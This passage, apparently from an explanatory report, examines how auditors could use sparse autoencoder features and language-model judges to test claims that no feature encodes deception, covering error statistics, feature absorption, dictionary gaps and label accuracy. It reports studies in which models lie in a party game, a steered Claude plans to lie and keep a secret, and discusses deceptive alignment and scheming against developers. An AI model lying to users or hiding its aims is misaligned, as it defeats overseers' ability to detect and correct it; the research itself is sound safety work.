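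They then looked at features in Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In a separate test on Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down didn't stop the model from lying.

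DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. They attribute the missed lies to the labels, or possibly to the features themselves. But verdicts on ordinary passages might not have helped. If the "deception and betrayal" feature fires on stories of betrayal, a judge would correctly say that its examples show deception, but the feature would still miss the lies.

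The best remedy is to write a clause that specifies who is doing what, as in "An AI assistant tells its user something that it has been given reason to think is false", and to include the model's own conversations in the text as well as web pages. The judge also needs enough context to tell whether a statement is false. In the game, "I am a Liberal" is a lie only because of the role the model received earlier, which a 32-token excerpt would leave out.

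Even so, the judge sees only the text, and a model that says something false by mistake may write the same words as one that is lying. Experiments like the game reduce this problem because the researchers know what information they gave the model, but these experiments don't show what the model "believed" in any stronger sense.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with features they hadn't picked by label. They gave a 70B Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. This doesn't establish that an approach without labels can detect dishonesty, because the features may detect trading instead. In a parallel analysis of an 8B model, the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". Testing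 this would require adding legal trades and checking whether they land in the same cluster as the insider trades.

Similar confusion can arise in ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) mentions a feature that seems to fire on musicians and stories about them, but many of the passages also refer to dangerous behaviour, harm or other sensitive topics. A judge who checks each passage would notice this, but the label "musicians" would leave it out. Stories about musicians often involve drugs or early death, though, so the feature might have a high rate of harmful content just because it fires on musicians. Comparing it with random text wouldn't settle this. The auditor would need to check whether harm is less common in passages about musicians on which the feature doesn't fire.

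### How a judge's errors add up

A judge who wrongly says yes to 1% of harmless passages sounds excellent. But suppose the auditor flags a feature if even one of its 100 examples gets a yes. For a completely harmless feature, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

if the errors are independent. The rule would flag 63% of harmless features, or about 83,000 in a dictionary of 131,072.

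Requiring more than one yes greatly reduces the number of harmless features the rule flags by mistake, to about 450 if it requires at least five and about nine if it requires at least seven. But the rule then misses features with only a few real violations. A feature that fires on a hundred harmless passages for every three in which a model plans sabotage would normally stay below the threshold, though an auditor might care about it more than any other.

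For serious clauses, it's better to keep the sensitive rule and have a second judge reread every passage that got a yes. A harmless feature has one such passage on average, so people could do this for a few thousand features, but not for a whole dictionary. If the second judge also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the share of harmless features flagged falls from 63% to about 1%. Two language models trained on similar data probably don't make independent errors, so a person, or at least a very different model, would be a better second judge.

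The auditor can also correct a feature's rate for errors. Let *f* be the share of harmless passages to which the judge wrongly says yes, and *h* the share of real violations that it catches. If the judge says yes to a share *o* of the passages, the true share *t* is

$$t = \frac{o - f}{h - f}$$

With *f* = 1% and *h* = 80%, feature 4127's rate rises from 10% to 11.4%, and the rate for random text falls from 2% to about 1.3%. The feature's examples now break the clause nine times as often as random text, up from five times. But this ratio is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If *f* were 1.9%, almost all the yeses for random text would be false alarms, and the ratio would be 81. An auditor needs a thousand or more harmless passages with known answers to tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 1.9%.

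These test passages should be mixed in with the rest so that the judge can't treat them differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used a similar precaution. A language model classified features from short lists of tokens without being told which features an automatic method had already accepted or rejected.

All of these calculations assume that the judge's errors are spread evenly, and they usually won't be. For example, if a feature fires on stage magic, a judge might wrongly count one conjuring trick in three as deceiving people, and the feature would easily pass the threshold of seven. A correction based on an average error rate would miss this, because the average comes mostly from passages about other things.

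A statistical method called model-X knockoffs can deal with part of this problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoders to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among everything a test picks out. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the variables under test that have no connection of their own with the outcome. If the test picks out many knockoffs, it is probably picking out many of the original variables by mistake too.

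An auditor could use a much simpler version of the idea by making up decoy features, each a set of 100 harmless passages on one subject, such as stage magic, poker, camouflage or surprise parties. If the rule flags 30 out of 200 decoys, the auditor has a rough estimate of how often it flags harmless features with a narrow theme. However, the decoys only cover subjects that somebody thought of.

### Features that share examples

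Suppose auditors check 1,000 features and report that 40 had examples that break the clause. These may not be 40 separate findings. Many features fire on the same text, so a few striking passages may appear in many example sets. A mistaken verdict on one of these passages could add a dozen features to the count.

*ConceptGuard* (2025) illustrates how much features can overlap. It describes a sparse autoencoder for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A language model sorted the active features into meaningful and junk. Of the 134 meaningful features, 131 fired strongly on prompts in one category, "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". It would be a mistake to count these as 131 independent pieces of evidence about that category.

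A formula from survey statistics shows how much difference this can make. If *n* verdicts have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 features and a correlation of only 0.05, the result is about 20.

The simplest remedy is to judge each passage once and reuse the verdict for every feature that fires on it. This saves money and shows the auditor when, for example, 40 flagged features depend on the same six passages. The report can then give the number of distinct passages and documents as well as features. To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor can recalculate the count many times, each time drawing whole documents at random with replacement, so that including or omitting a document affects all the features that share it.

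Even with perfect statistics, the number of flagged features wouldn't mean much. A larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, so a developer might find 4 features related to deception in a small dictionary and 60 in a large one for the same model. The reverse can also happen. If a developer reports that the number of worrying features has fallen from 60 to 4, the first thing to check is whether it has changed dictionaries. Grouping features that fire on mostly the same passages would be more useful, as would reporting the share of violating passages that activate at least one flagged feature.

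### Policies that contain examples

So far, the policy has been a sentence and the examples have come from the feature, but many real policies include their own examples. Article 6(5) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to give practical examples of high-risk AI systems, which face stricter rules, and of systems that aren't high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does so, but adds that the examples aren't exhaustive and may change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

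Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the examples come in three groups: high-risk systems, systems that are not high-risk, and systems in a high-risk area that fall under an exemption in Article 6(3). McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that a tool that ranks or shortlists job candidates is in the first group. For critical infrastructure, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the draft excludes systems that only provide information or improve efficiency, and systems intended solely for cybersecurity. These exclusions are the kind of near misses an auditor would want for a feature.

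A company with an unlisted system still has to decide which examples the system resembles, and the reasons given with the examples help. Cuatrecasas notes, for instance, that a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Someone who had only the lists might match a new system to an exempt one because both sort job applications, and overlook the profiling. If two readers disagree, the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act with authority.

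OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also combines rules with examples, using sample dialogues to illustrate many of its principles. In the first version, from 2024, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the model should refuse. Another user says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model should help. These examples illustrate a distinction that would be awkward to state as a rule, but a judge must still decide whether the model should help a user who asks the second question without mentioning a shop.

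Language models that act as judges already receive policies in this form. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, one model writes requests that sound harmful but aren't, and another accepts or rejects them. The judge's instructions contain a definition, a warning against being too cautious, and sample requests with the right verdict. In one case, the judge rejected a question about tracking an official's "private and professional schedule" to turn up and protest, and gave the one-sentence reason that tracking a private schedule is stalking. It accepted a new version about monitoring the official's "upcoming public appearances". A person can check the judge's reason against the policy much more easily than a bare yes or no.

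### What inspectors do with reference radiographs

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, reviewed systems that explain a neural network's output by showing similar past cases. Such a system might justify a predicted house price by pointing to comparable houses and their sale prices. Keane and Kenny note that researchers have done little user testing of the "natural" transparency they often claim for reasoning from cases. People sometimes assume that comparison with examples is easy to follow because experts reason that way themselves. Keane and Kenny also point out that the explanation depends on how much weight the system gives to each property, such as size or location, and on whether the user knows enough to relate the cases to one another.

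Foundries compare castings with samples in a more disciplined way. A metal casting can contain gas bubbles, bits of sand, or cavities where the metal shrank as it cooled, and an X-ray image (radiograph) shows them as lighter or darker patches. It's hard to say in words how much porosity is too much, because size, number and spacing all matter. So the standards body ASTM International publishes sets of reference radiographs. Its set for steel castings up to two inches thick shows gas porosity, sand and slag inclusions, and several kinds of shrinkage, each at five levels of severity. The buyer and the foundry agree on the worst acceptable level for each kind of flaw. An inspector then holds the casting's radiograph next to the reference for that level and decides whether the casting is worse.

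The inspector doesn't need a definition of level 3 porosity because the reference image serves as one. This is about as close as any real standard comes to a policy given by example, and several things make it auditable.

The sample images are fixed, so everyone compares castings with the same ones and can return to them in a dispute years later. A feature's example set can change whenever someone runs the model on different text. An auditor who wants to use passages as a standard should freeze them, then record any later change and the reason for it.

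The grades are ordered, so if one inspector calls a casting level 2 and a colleague calls it level 3, they know how far apart they are and whether the difference matters for a contract that allows level 3. A policy on deception could also have a scale, perhaps running from a polite "I'm fine" to hiding from the user that a backup was deleted, with several passages at each level. But people might not agree on the order. A small lie about something important and a big lie about something trivial are hard to rank on one scale, just as porosity and shrinkage need separate scales.

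Inspectors are also trained and usually certified, and they know which marks on a film come from dust or scratches. A foundry can measure their agreement by giving several of them the same films without telling them the earlier ratings. The equivalent for a language model that judges passages is to test it on passages people have already graded, and to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the prompt. Good results on SAFER's broad safety scale wouldn't show that a judge can grade deception.

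The foundry's standard also relies on words. It lists the kinds of flaw and specifies which thicknesses and types of radiation each set of images is for, so the inspector knows what to compare and what to ignore. File D, the 50 passages meant to replace the word "deception", had no such instructions.

A foundry can also test whether level 3 porosity makes a casting too weak by cutting it open or loading it until it breaks. For passages, the nearest equivalent is an experiment like DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, where the researchers know what the model was told and can compare the judge's verdict with that. Most of the text in an example set comes with no record of what the model was told.

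## Testing the claim that no feature encodes deception

A few dozen well-chosen passages can do a lot to support a claim about one feature, such as "Feature 4127 fires on deception". But a safety case may also need to state that something is absent. "No feature encodes deception" is a claim about every feature, and a single counterexample refutes it. An auditor can collect any number of harmless examples without ruling out a counterexample.

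### The hope of checking every feature

In 2022, two years before Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the company explained why they wanted a complete list of a model's features. They hoped to become confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. With a complete list, researchers could make statements about all the features, much as a chemist who knows every ingredient of a medicine can say that it contains no penicillin. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

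Enumerative safety is the strategy of listing all of a network's features and checking that none is dangerous. The main obstacle was that networks store more features than they have neurons, so researchers couldn't just check the neurons one at a time. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around this.

The motive for enumerative safety remains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that we struggle to rule out behaviour such as deception because we don't understand models' internal mechanisms. But *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticises the strategy and argues that preventive measures against deception look much more workable. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the strategy's assumption that, roughly, features are the basic units of everything a model computes. According to the essay, this assumption is probably false,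 and if so, checking every feature may not be a good way to establish that a model is safe.

### Four claims in one sentence

The author of a safety case who writes "No feature encodes deception" has to defend at least four claims:

- The check covered every feature in the dictionary, including those that hardly ever fire.
- The result holds for every input the model could receive in use, as well as for the text in the check.
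- "Encodes deception" has a definition clear enough for two people to reach the same verdict.
- The dictionary contains everything that the model could use to deceive someone.

Taken literally, the claim that no feature encodes deception is still false of any capable model. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The strongest examples for the treacherous-turn feature include a company that changes its behaviour after a takeover and online platforms that introduce adverts once they dominate their market. Those for biding time include an army that puts up with humiliation because it is too weak to fight.

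These features didn't surprise Templeton and colleagues, since the model had learned from many stories of people betraying one another. A model without any such features would presumably be bad at summarising *Othello* or warning a user about a phishing email. If an auditor searched a capable model's dictionary and found no features related to deception, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the dictionary or the search.

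The definition of deception also makes the claim hard to test. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model of this type can't delete part of a conversation it is still processing. The reply was false, but people also say "consider it forgotten" without deceiving anyone. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about this exchange and still disagree about whether it was deceptive.

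### From having a feature to using it

Elhage and colleagues expected models to represent bad behaviour, because models need to represent the world. They suggested that researchers might one day make subtler claims, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguished knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in the real world.

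A more useful claim for a safety case would therefore be "No feature in this dictionary causes the model to deceive its users in this deployment". This claim can be true even if the model has features for treachery, as long as it uses them only to understand novels and emails. However, it is harder to support with example passages, because they show where a feature fires but not what effect it has.

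Researchers can test what a feature does by changing its activation. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the feature can contribute to deception when researchers force it far beyond its normal range, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

Features with no apparent link to deception can also matter. Just before Claude claimed to have forgotten the word, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Its top examples include someone in a "terrible quandary" and someone torn over an arbitration clause. Setting the feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have predicted that the feature was involved. An auditor who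 checked its example passages against a policy on deception would almost certainly have judged the feature harmless.

Looking for the most active features doesn't solve this problem. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it answered "Sacramento". They then switched off each active feature in turn to measure its effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The feature for California had one of the five largest effects but ranked 97th by activation.

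Switching features off one at a time is slow, so Templeton and colleagues also used an estimate called attribution. In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, the attribution of feature *i* is

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \; \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the model's scores for two possible next tokens. The gradient (∇) shows how the difference between the scores would change with a small change in the model's activity **x**. Multiplying by the feature's direction and activation estimates how much the feature is pushing the model towards A and away from B. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest measured effects, although Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

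An auditor could use the same method on questions with known answers, taking the false answer as A and the true one as B. This would produce examples of each feature's effects, which are much closer to what the safety case needs than passages on which the feature fired. But the auditor would still have to decide how many examples are enough.

### How many harmless examples are enough

Suppose an auditor draws *n* of a feature's firings at random, and a perfect judge finds that none of them involves deception. If the true share of deceptive firings is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

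$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 examples, the limit is 13.9%. So 20 randomly chosen examples could all be harmless even if one in eight of the passages that activate the feature were deceptive. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor needs 299 examples, all harmless. If one of the 299 is deceptive, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

That is for one feature. In a dictionary of 16,384, if every feature had a true share of 1%, about 800 would pass the test by luck. The simplest remedy, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of features, *F*. The number of examples needed for each feature is then

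$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/F)}{\ln(0.99)}$$

rounded up to a whole number.

| Features checked | Harmless examples needed per feature | Verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 16,384 | 1,264 | 20.7 million |
| 34 million | 2,024 | 69 billion |

The number of examples per feature grows slowly, so most of the work in the last row is due to the dictionary's size. The work might still be affordable. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per verdict, checking the smaller dictionary would cost about $21,000 and the larger one about $69 million. Each passage activates many features, so the auditor could pay much less by reusing verdicts.

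Rare features are a bigger problem because collecting 2,024 firings of a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would take about 20 billion tokens of text. The auditor would also need a second judge to recheck each yes, since even rare errors by the first judge would otherwise make practically every harmless feature fail.

Checking a random sample of features would not be enough to show that none encodes deception. If 299 features drawn from the larger dictionary were all harmless, the auditor could conclude that fewer than 1% of its 34 million features are harmful. That would still leave room for nearly 340,000 harmful features, when the safety case requires that there be none.

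### Top examples and low rates

These limits don't apply to top examples, because the formula requires every firing to have had the same chance of selection. If a feature has fired 100,000 times, its top 20 examples are only the strongest 0.02% of its firings. All 20 could be harmless even if many of the other 99,980 are deceptive.

Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most impact on a model's behaviour, which is a reason to give them more weight. An auditor who agrees could sample firings with probability proportional to their strength. The formula would then bound the share of the feature's total activation that falls on deception. This bound is reasonable to report, but it can be low even if the feature fires weakly on a great many lies.

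A limit of 1% may also permit a lot of deception. If a feature fires once in 10,000 tokens and the model processes a billion tokens a day, the feature fires 100,000 times a day, and up to 1,000 of those firings could involve deception. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million harmless examples for a single feature, even without correcting for checking many features. An auditor can establish a limit of zero only for a fixed body of text, by checking every firing in it, because no finite sample can rule out deception across an unlimited number of future inputs.

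Zero deceptive examples would be the wrong target for many features. A feature for commas fires in deceptive passages because they contain commas. If 2% of all passages involve deception, about 2% of this feature's examples will too, and the chance of finding none in 299 is about one in 400. So the auditor still needs to compare the feature's examples with ordinary text, or use a narrow clause such as "An AI assistant misleads its user".

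### Features with no ordinary examples

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how the developer in Anthropic's sketch would find the features that matter most. A high-concern feature, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never fire in normal use. But dictionaries generally learn only features that occur in their training data, and automatic labelling needs examples of the feature firing. With no examples, the upper limit on the share of a feature's firings that are deceptive is 100%.

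Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to produce examples. The developer could train the dictionary on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope that its features carry over, or run the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write. Prompting the model to misbehave probably isn't sufficient, because a model safe enough to release shouldn't take catastrophic actions even when told to. Artificially changing the model's activity might work, but it's unclear how to train a dictionary on the altered model and then apply it to the normal one.

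He thought the problem was easier for features that are worrying only in some contexts. A model might lie while playing a shady car salesman or a party game, and the dictionary could learn a deception feature from those harmless lies. The same feature might then fire when the model assures a user that code with a backdoor is safe. Somebody would have to test whether it does, ideally on a realistic model organism. He also mentioned catching the first model that schemes against its developer and testing on that, which he called a risky game.

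Roger Grosse agreed that finding such features is an open problem that may not be solvable. He found Goldowsky-Dill's suggestions plausible and also suggested combining features. This would widen the search considerably, since even a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million possible pairs.

Templeton and colleagues noticed that features in Claude 3 Sonnet often fire on both abstract discussion of something and concrete instances of it. For example, one feature fires on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contains them. If this holds for treachery, a dictionary could learn the feature that would fire in a real case from ordinary text about treachery. But Templeton and colleagues call the observation very preliminary. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiment, features labelled as deception mostly stayed inactive while models lied, which is a reason not to rely on the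 observation.

About 65% of the features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, or 22 million, never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Many of these may never fire on any input because training was imperfect. But a feature's failure to fire on the sample shows only that it probably fires on fewer than three tokens in 10 million. If the model processed a billion tokens a day, the feature could still fire nearly 300 times a day.

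### How one feature can absorb part of another

Feature absorption, as when an algebra feature fires instead of a general one for mathematics, results from the pressure to keep the sum of the activations small. The same could happen with deception. Suppose a model represents deception as one direction in its activity and phishing as another, at right angles to the first. Phishing is always deceptive, so a phishing email produces one unit of each. If all the dictionary's directions have length 1, it can represent the email in two ways:

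- The deception feature and the phishing feature each fire with a strength of 1, a total of 2.
- A single feature pointing diagonally between the two directions fires with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

Both reconstruct the model's activity perfectly, and the second has a lower total, so training favours it. The deception feature then fires on other kinds of deception but not on phishing.

This doesn't necessarily undermine a claim about the whole dictionary, because an auditor who checks every feature will also check the phishing one. Absorption is a bigger problem when the absorbing feature looks harmless. A feature that fires on the word "Ponzi" may have absorbed part of the deception direction, but its examples would be news reports and history lessons about fraud. A judge would correctly find that none of them shows an AI assistant misleading its user, but the auditor wouldn't learn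 that the feature adds part of the deception direction to the model's activations each time it fires.

Absorption also weakens experiments that switch features off. When an auditor switches off the general deception feature, other features may still carry part of the same direction. So even if the model behaves as before, its behaviour may still depend on deception.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give absorption as one reason they doubt that sparse autoencoders find a model's true concepts, if such concepts exist. They also report that the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, a fairly small change to the training method, seems to have made substantial progress against absorption. An auditor should therefore check which kind of autoencoder produced the dictionary.

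### Activity outside the dictionary

Checking every feature in a dictionary can still miss concepts that the dictionary doesn't contain. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. The unexplained part could be mostly noise, or it could include something important that takes up very little variance, so this figure doesn't measure what share of the model's concepts the dictionaries missed.

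Templeton and colleagues tested coverage with concepts they knew the model had. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but in the largest dictionary they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Common concepts were more likely to have features. As a rough guide, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features to have its own feature. Deception in general is common enough to have one, but a particular way of cheating on a safety test may be too rare.

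A combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would specify together. A plan to deceive someone could similarly consist of several features that each look harmless. Templeton and colleagues also think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

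Smith and colleagues have more direct evidence that dictionaries lose information relevant to safety. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on others, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. The results on the unfamiliar requests were as follows:

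- A probe that used the model's full activity was almost perfect.
- A probe that used about 20 features was distinctly worse, although it had done well on familiar kinds of request.
- A probe that used the dictionary's whole reconstruction was also significantly worse than the one that used the full activity.

The last result matters most because the reconstruction contains the contributions of all the active features. If a probe does worse on the reconstruction than on the original activity, the dictionary has probably discarded information about harmful intent. An auditor could have read every example of every feature without finding that information.

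Part of this loss may be avoidable. When Smith and colleagues trained the dictionary further on conversations, the gap between the feature-based probes and the full-activity probe shrank by about half. They also point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. The full-activity probe might be detecting a mixture of many other concepts.

Another way to check a dictionary is to feed its reconstruction back into the model and measure how much the output changes. Lucius Bushnaq warns that the same change in output can reflect far more damage in a stronger model. He suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output considerably, while GPT-4 might still predict most common tokens with only 5% of its circuits left. He also argues that the features a model uses to compute needn't form a dictionary for its activity.

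Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate based on this kind of substitution. It puts an upper limit on the original model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by way of the reconstruction:

$$R(M) \leq R(h) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

*R*(*M*) is the model's loss. *R*(*h*) is its loss when it runs on reconstructions that use only features seen in an earlier sample of text, and ε is the average change in loss due to reconstruction. η is the share of new inputs that need a feature not seen in that sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds a margin for sampling error.

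Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative if its limit is lower than the loss from treating every token as equally likely, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. For layers 4 to 16 of that model, the limit would stay above 16.97 bits however much text they tested. Later layers had lower limits. At layer 30, one version of the certificate gave a limit of 7.9 bits, compared with a measured loss of about 5.3 bits. A layer's position made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

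A test that a dictionary can fail is useful, and an auditor should be wary of a claim that no feature encodes deception if it is based on a dictionary for layer 4. But beating a uniform guess is a very low bar. Even at layer 30, the reconstruction left Llama's most likely next token unchanged only 67% of the time.

Average loss also barely reflects rare events. If the model deceives someone in one text out of a million, and the reconstruction drops everything relevant to that text, the average loss changes by at most 0.00002 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not claim to detect such events, and they exclude the question of whether individual features are interpretable.

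### What labels would change

If each feature had a label in words, an auditor could ask one question about each of the 34 million labels instead of collecting 69 billion verdicts. But whoever wrote the labels also had to rely on a sample. Paulo and colleagues used forty passages per feature. If all forty were chosen at random and were harmless, the upper limit on the share of deceptive firings would still be 7.2%, and a label that doesn't mention deception can't lower that limit.

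Labels based on examples have the same gaps as the examples. A feature that has never fired has no examples for a labeller to read. If absorption has stopped the deception feature from firing on phishing, its label may leave out phishing or wrongly include it. Nobody can label activity that the dictionary doesn't capture.

Some methods describe a feature without examples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use one called the logit lens, which lists the words that a feature's direction would make more likely if it acted directly on the model's output. For one feature at layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, the list began with "silent", "silence" and "quiet". At layer 12, a typical list was "isses", "/full" and "ARRIER". So the method might give an auditor a first idea of what a silent feature near the end of a model does. It looks much less useful in the middle, where Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries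 because they expected to find abstract features there.

Labels still help an auditor decide what to test. For example, an auditor who sees the label "treacherous turns" could give a coding agent a chance to betray its user. That test might produce a counterexample to the claim that no feature encodes deception far sooner than thousands more passages about company takeovers would.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

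Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind. He had once accepted the argument that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes. He now thinks this argument applies a double standard, because it treats the flaws in behavioural tests as fundamental while overlooking equally serious flaws in interpretability.

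One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no deception circuit may simply have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure. They also have no record of the true features to measure their progress against. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned behaviour. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he can't be certain. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with their tools.

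His conclusion is about very high reliability (he tentatively suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) and systems far more intelligent than people. He doesn't think behavioural tests can achieve that reliability either. He also allows for surprises if large numbers of advanced AI systems take over the research, and mentions that they could inspect every feature in detail. Such inspection would help with the billions of verdicts, but not with whatever the dictionary leaves out.

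Nanda still wants researchers to pursue interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. Probes that need little compute could monitor all of a model's activity and trigger slower, more intensive checks when they detect something. Researchers could also use features to make a model believe that nobody is testing it, or to investigate a strange incident and suggest explanations that they can verify by other means. Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, also think that a decent approximation of a model's computation might be good enough to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

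It seems right to treat a search that finds nothing as evidence that lowers the probability of deception. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor initially gives a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that a search of its features would find nothing in 50% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about 5.5%. That result can help a developer decide what to test next, but it is far from enough to justify the claim "No feature encodes deception".

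How much the feature search adds also depends on whether it catches the deceptive models that other tests miss. If behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and the feature search misses 50%, the two together miss 5% if their failures are independent. If the search also misses every deceptive model that the behavioural tests miss, the two together still miss 10%. A developer can estimate this overlap by running both on the same model organisms, but the overlap may differ for models that were not deliberately trained to deceive.

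## Turning examples into words, patterns or new terms

To make a claim about feature 4127, a developer has to turn its examples into something that fits in a sentence, usually a label in ordinary English. Researchers have also tried a small language of patterns, new words that a model learns from examples, and programs that describe a model's internal state directly. All of these lose some of the information in the examples, and some also add information that wasn't there.

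### Scoring a label

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a rule for sorting passages into those that activate a feature and those that don't. They give the label to a language model acting as judge and test it in two main ways:

- In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place.

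Suppose a feature fires on the word "of", but only in legal contracts, and its label is "the word 'of'". The label will do well in fuzzing because it picks out the right token. It will do badly in detection because nearly every English passage contains "of", so the judge will mark almost all of them as matches. An auditor can therefore use a high fuzzing score and a low detection score to spot a label that names the right word but leaves out the context the feature depends on.

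People also rated how well labels described passages, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the two tests together cost about $1,260 per 100,000 features. At that price, scoring labels for all 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $430,000.

Using a better writer didn't help much. Labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a person all scored about the same. Paulo and colleagues admit that the choice of non-activating passages needs work, since a label that is much too broad can score well if none of those passages is a near miss.

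Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the passages that activate them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a test called intervention scoring. They turn a feature up while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability the judge assigns to the label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. An auditor who discarded every feature with a poor fuzzing score would lose some whose effects are easy to describe, and effects usually matter more in a safety case than the activating passages do.

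### How often labels are right

OpenAI produced the first large set of machine-written labels in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

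GPT-4's scores barely helped to identify which of these 300 labels were accurate. Huang and colleagues explain why using the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong, but it will probably get a perfect score. GPT-4 computed each score from just ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, and a random excerpt will hardly ever mention 2001.

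They also checked whether the model used the neurons as the labels suggested. For a neuron labelled with years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is" while replacing the neuron's activation with its value from a sentence about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the model's answer should change to match the other sentence's year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels described.

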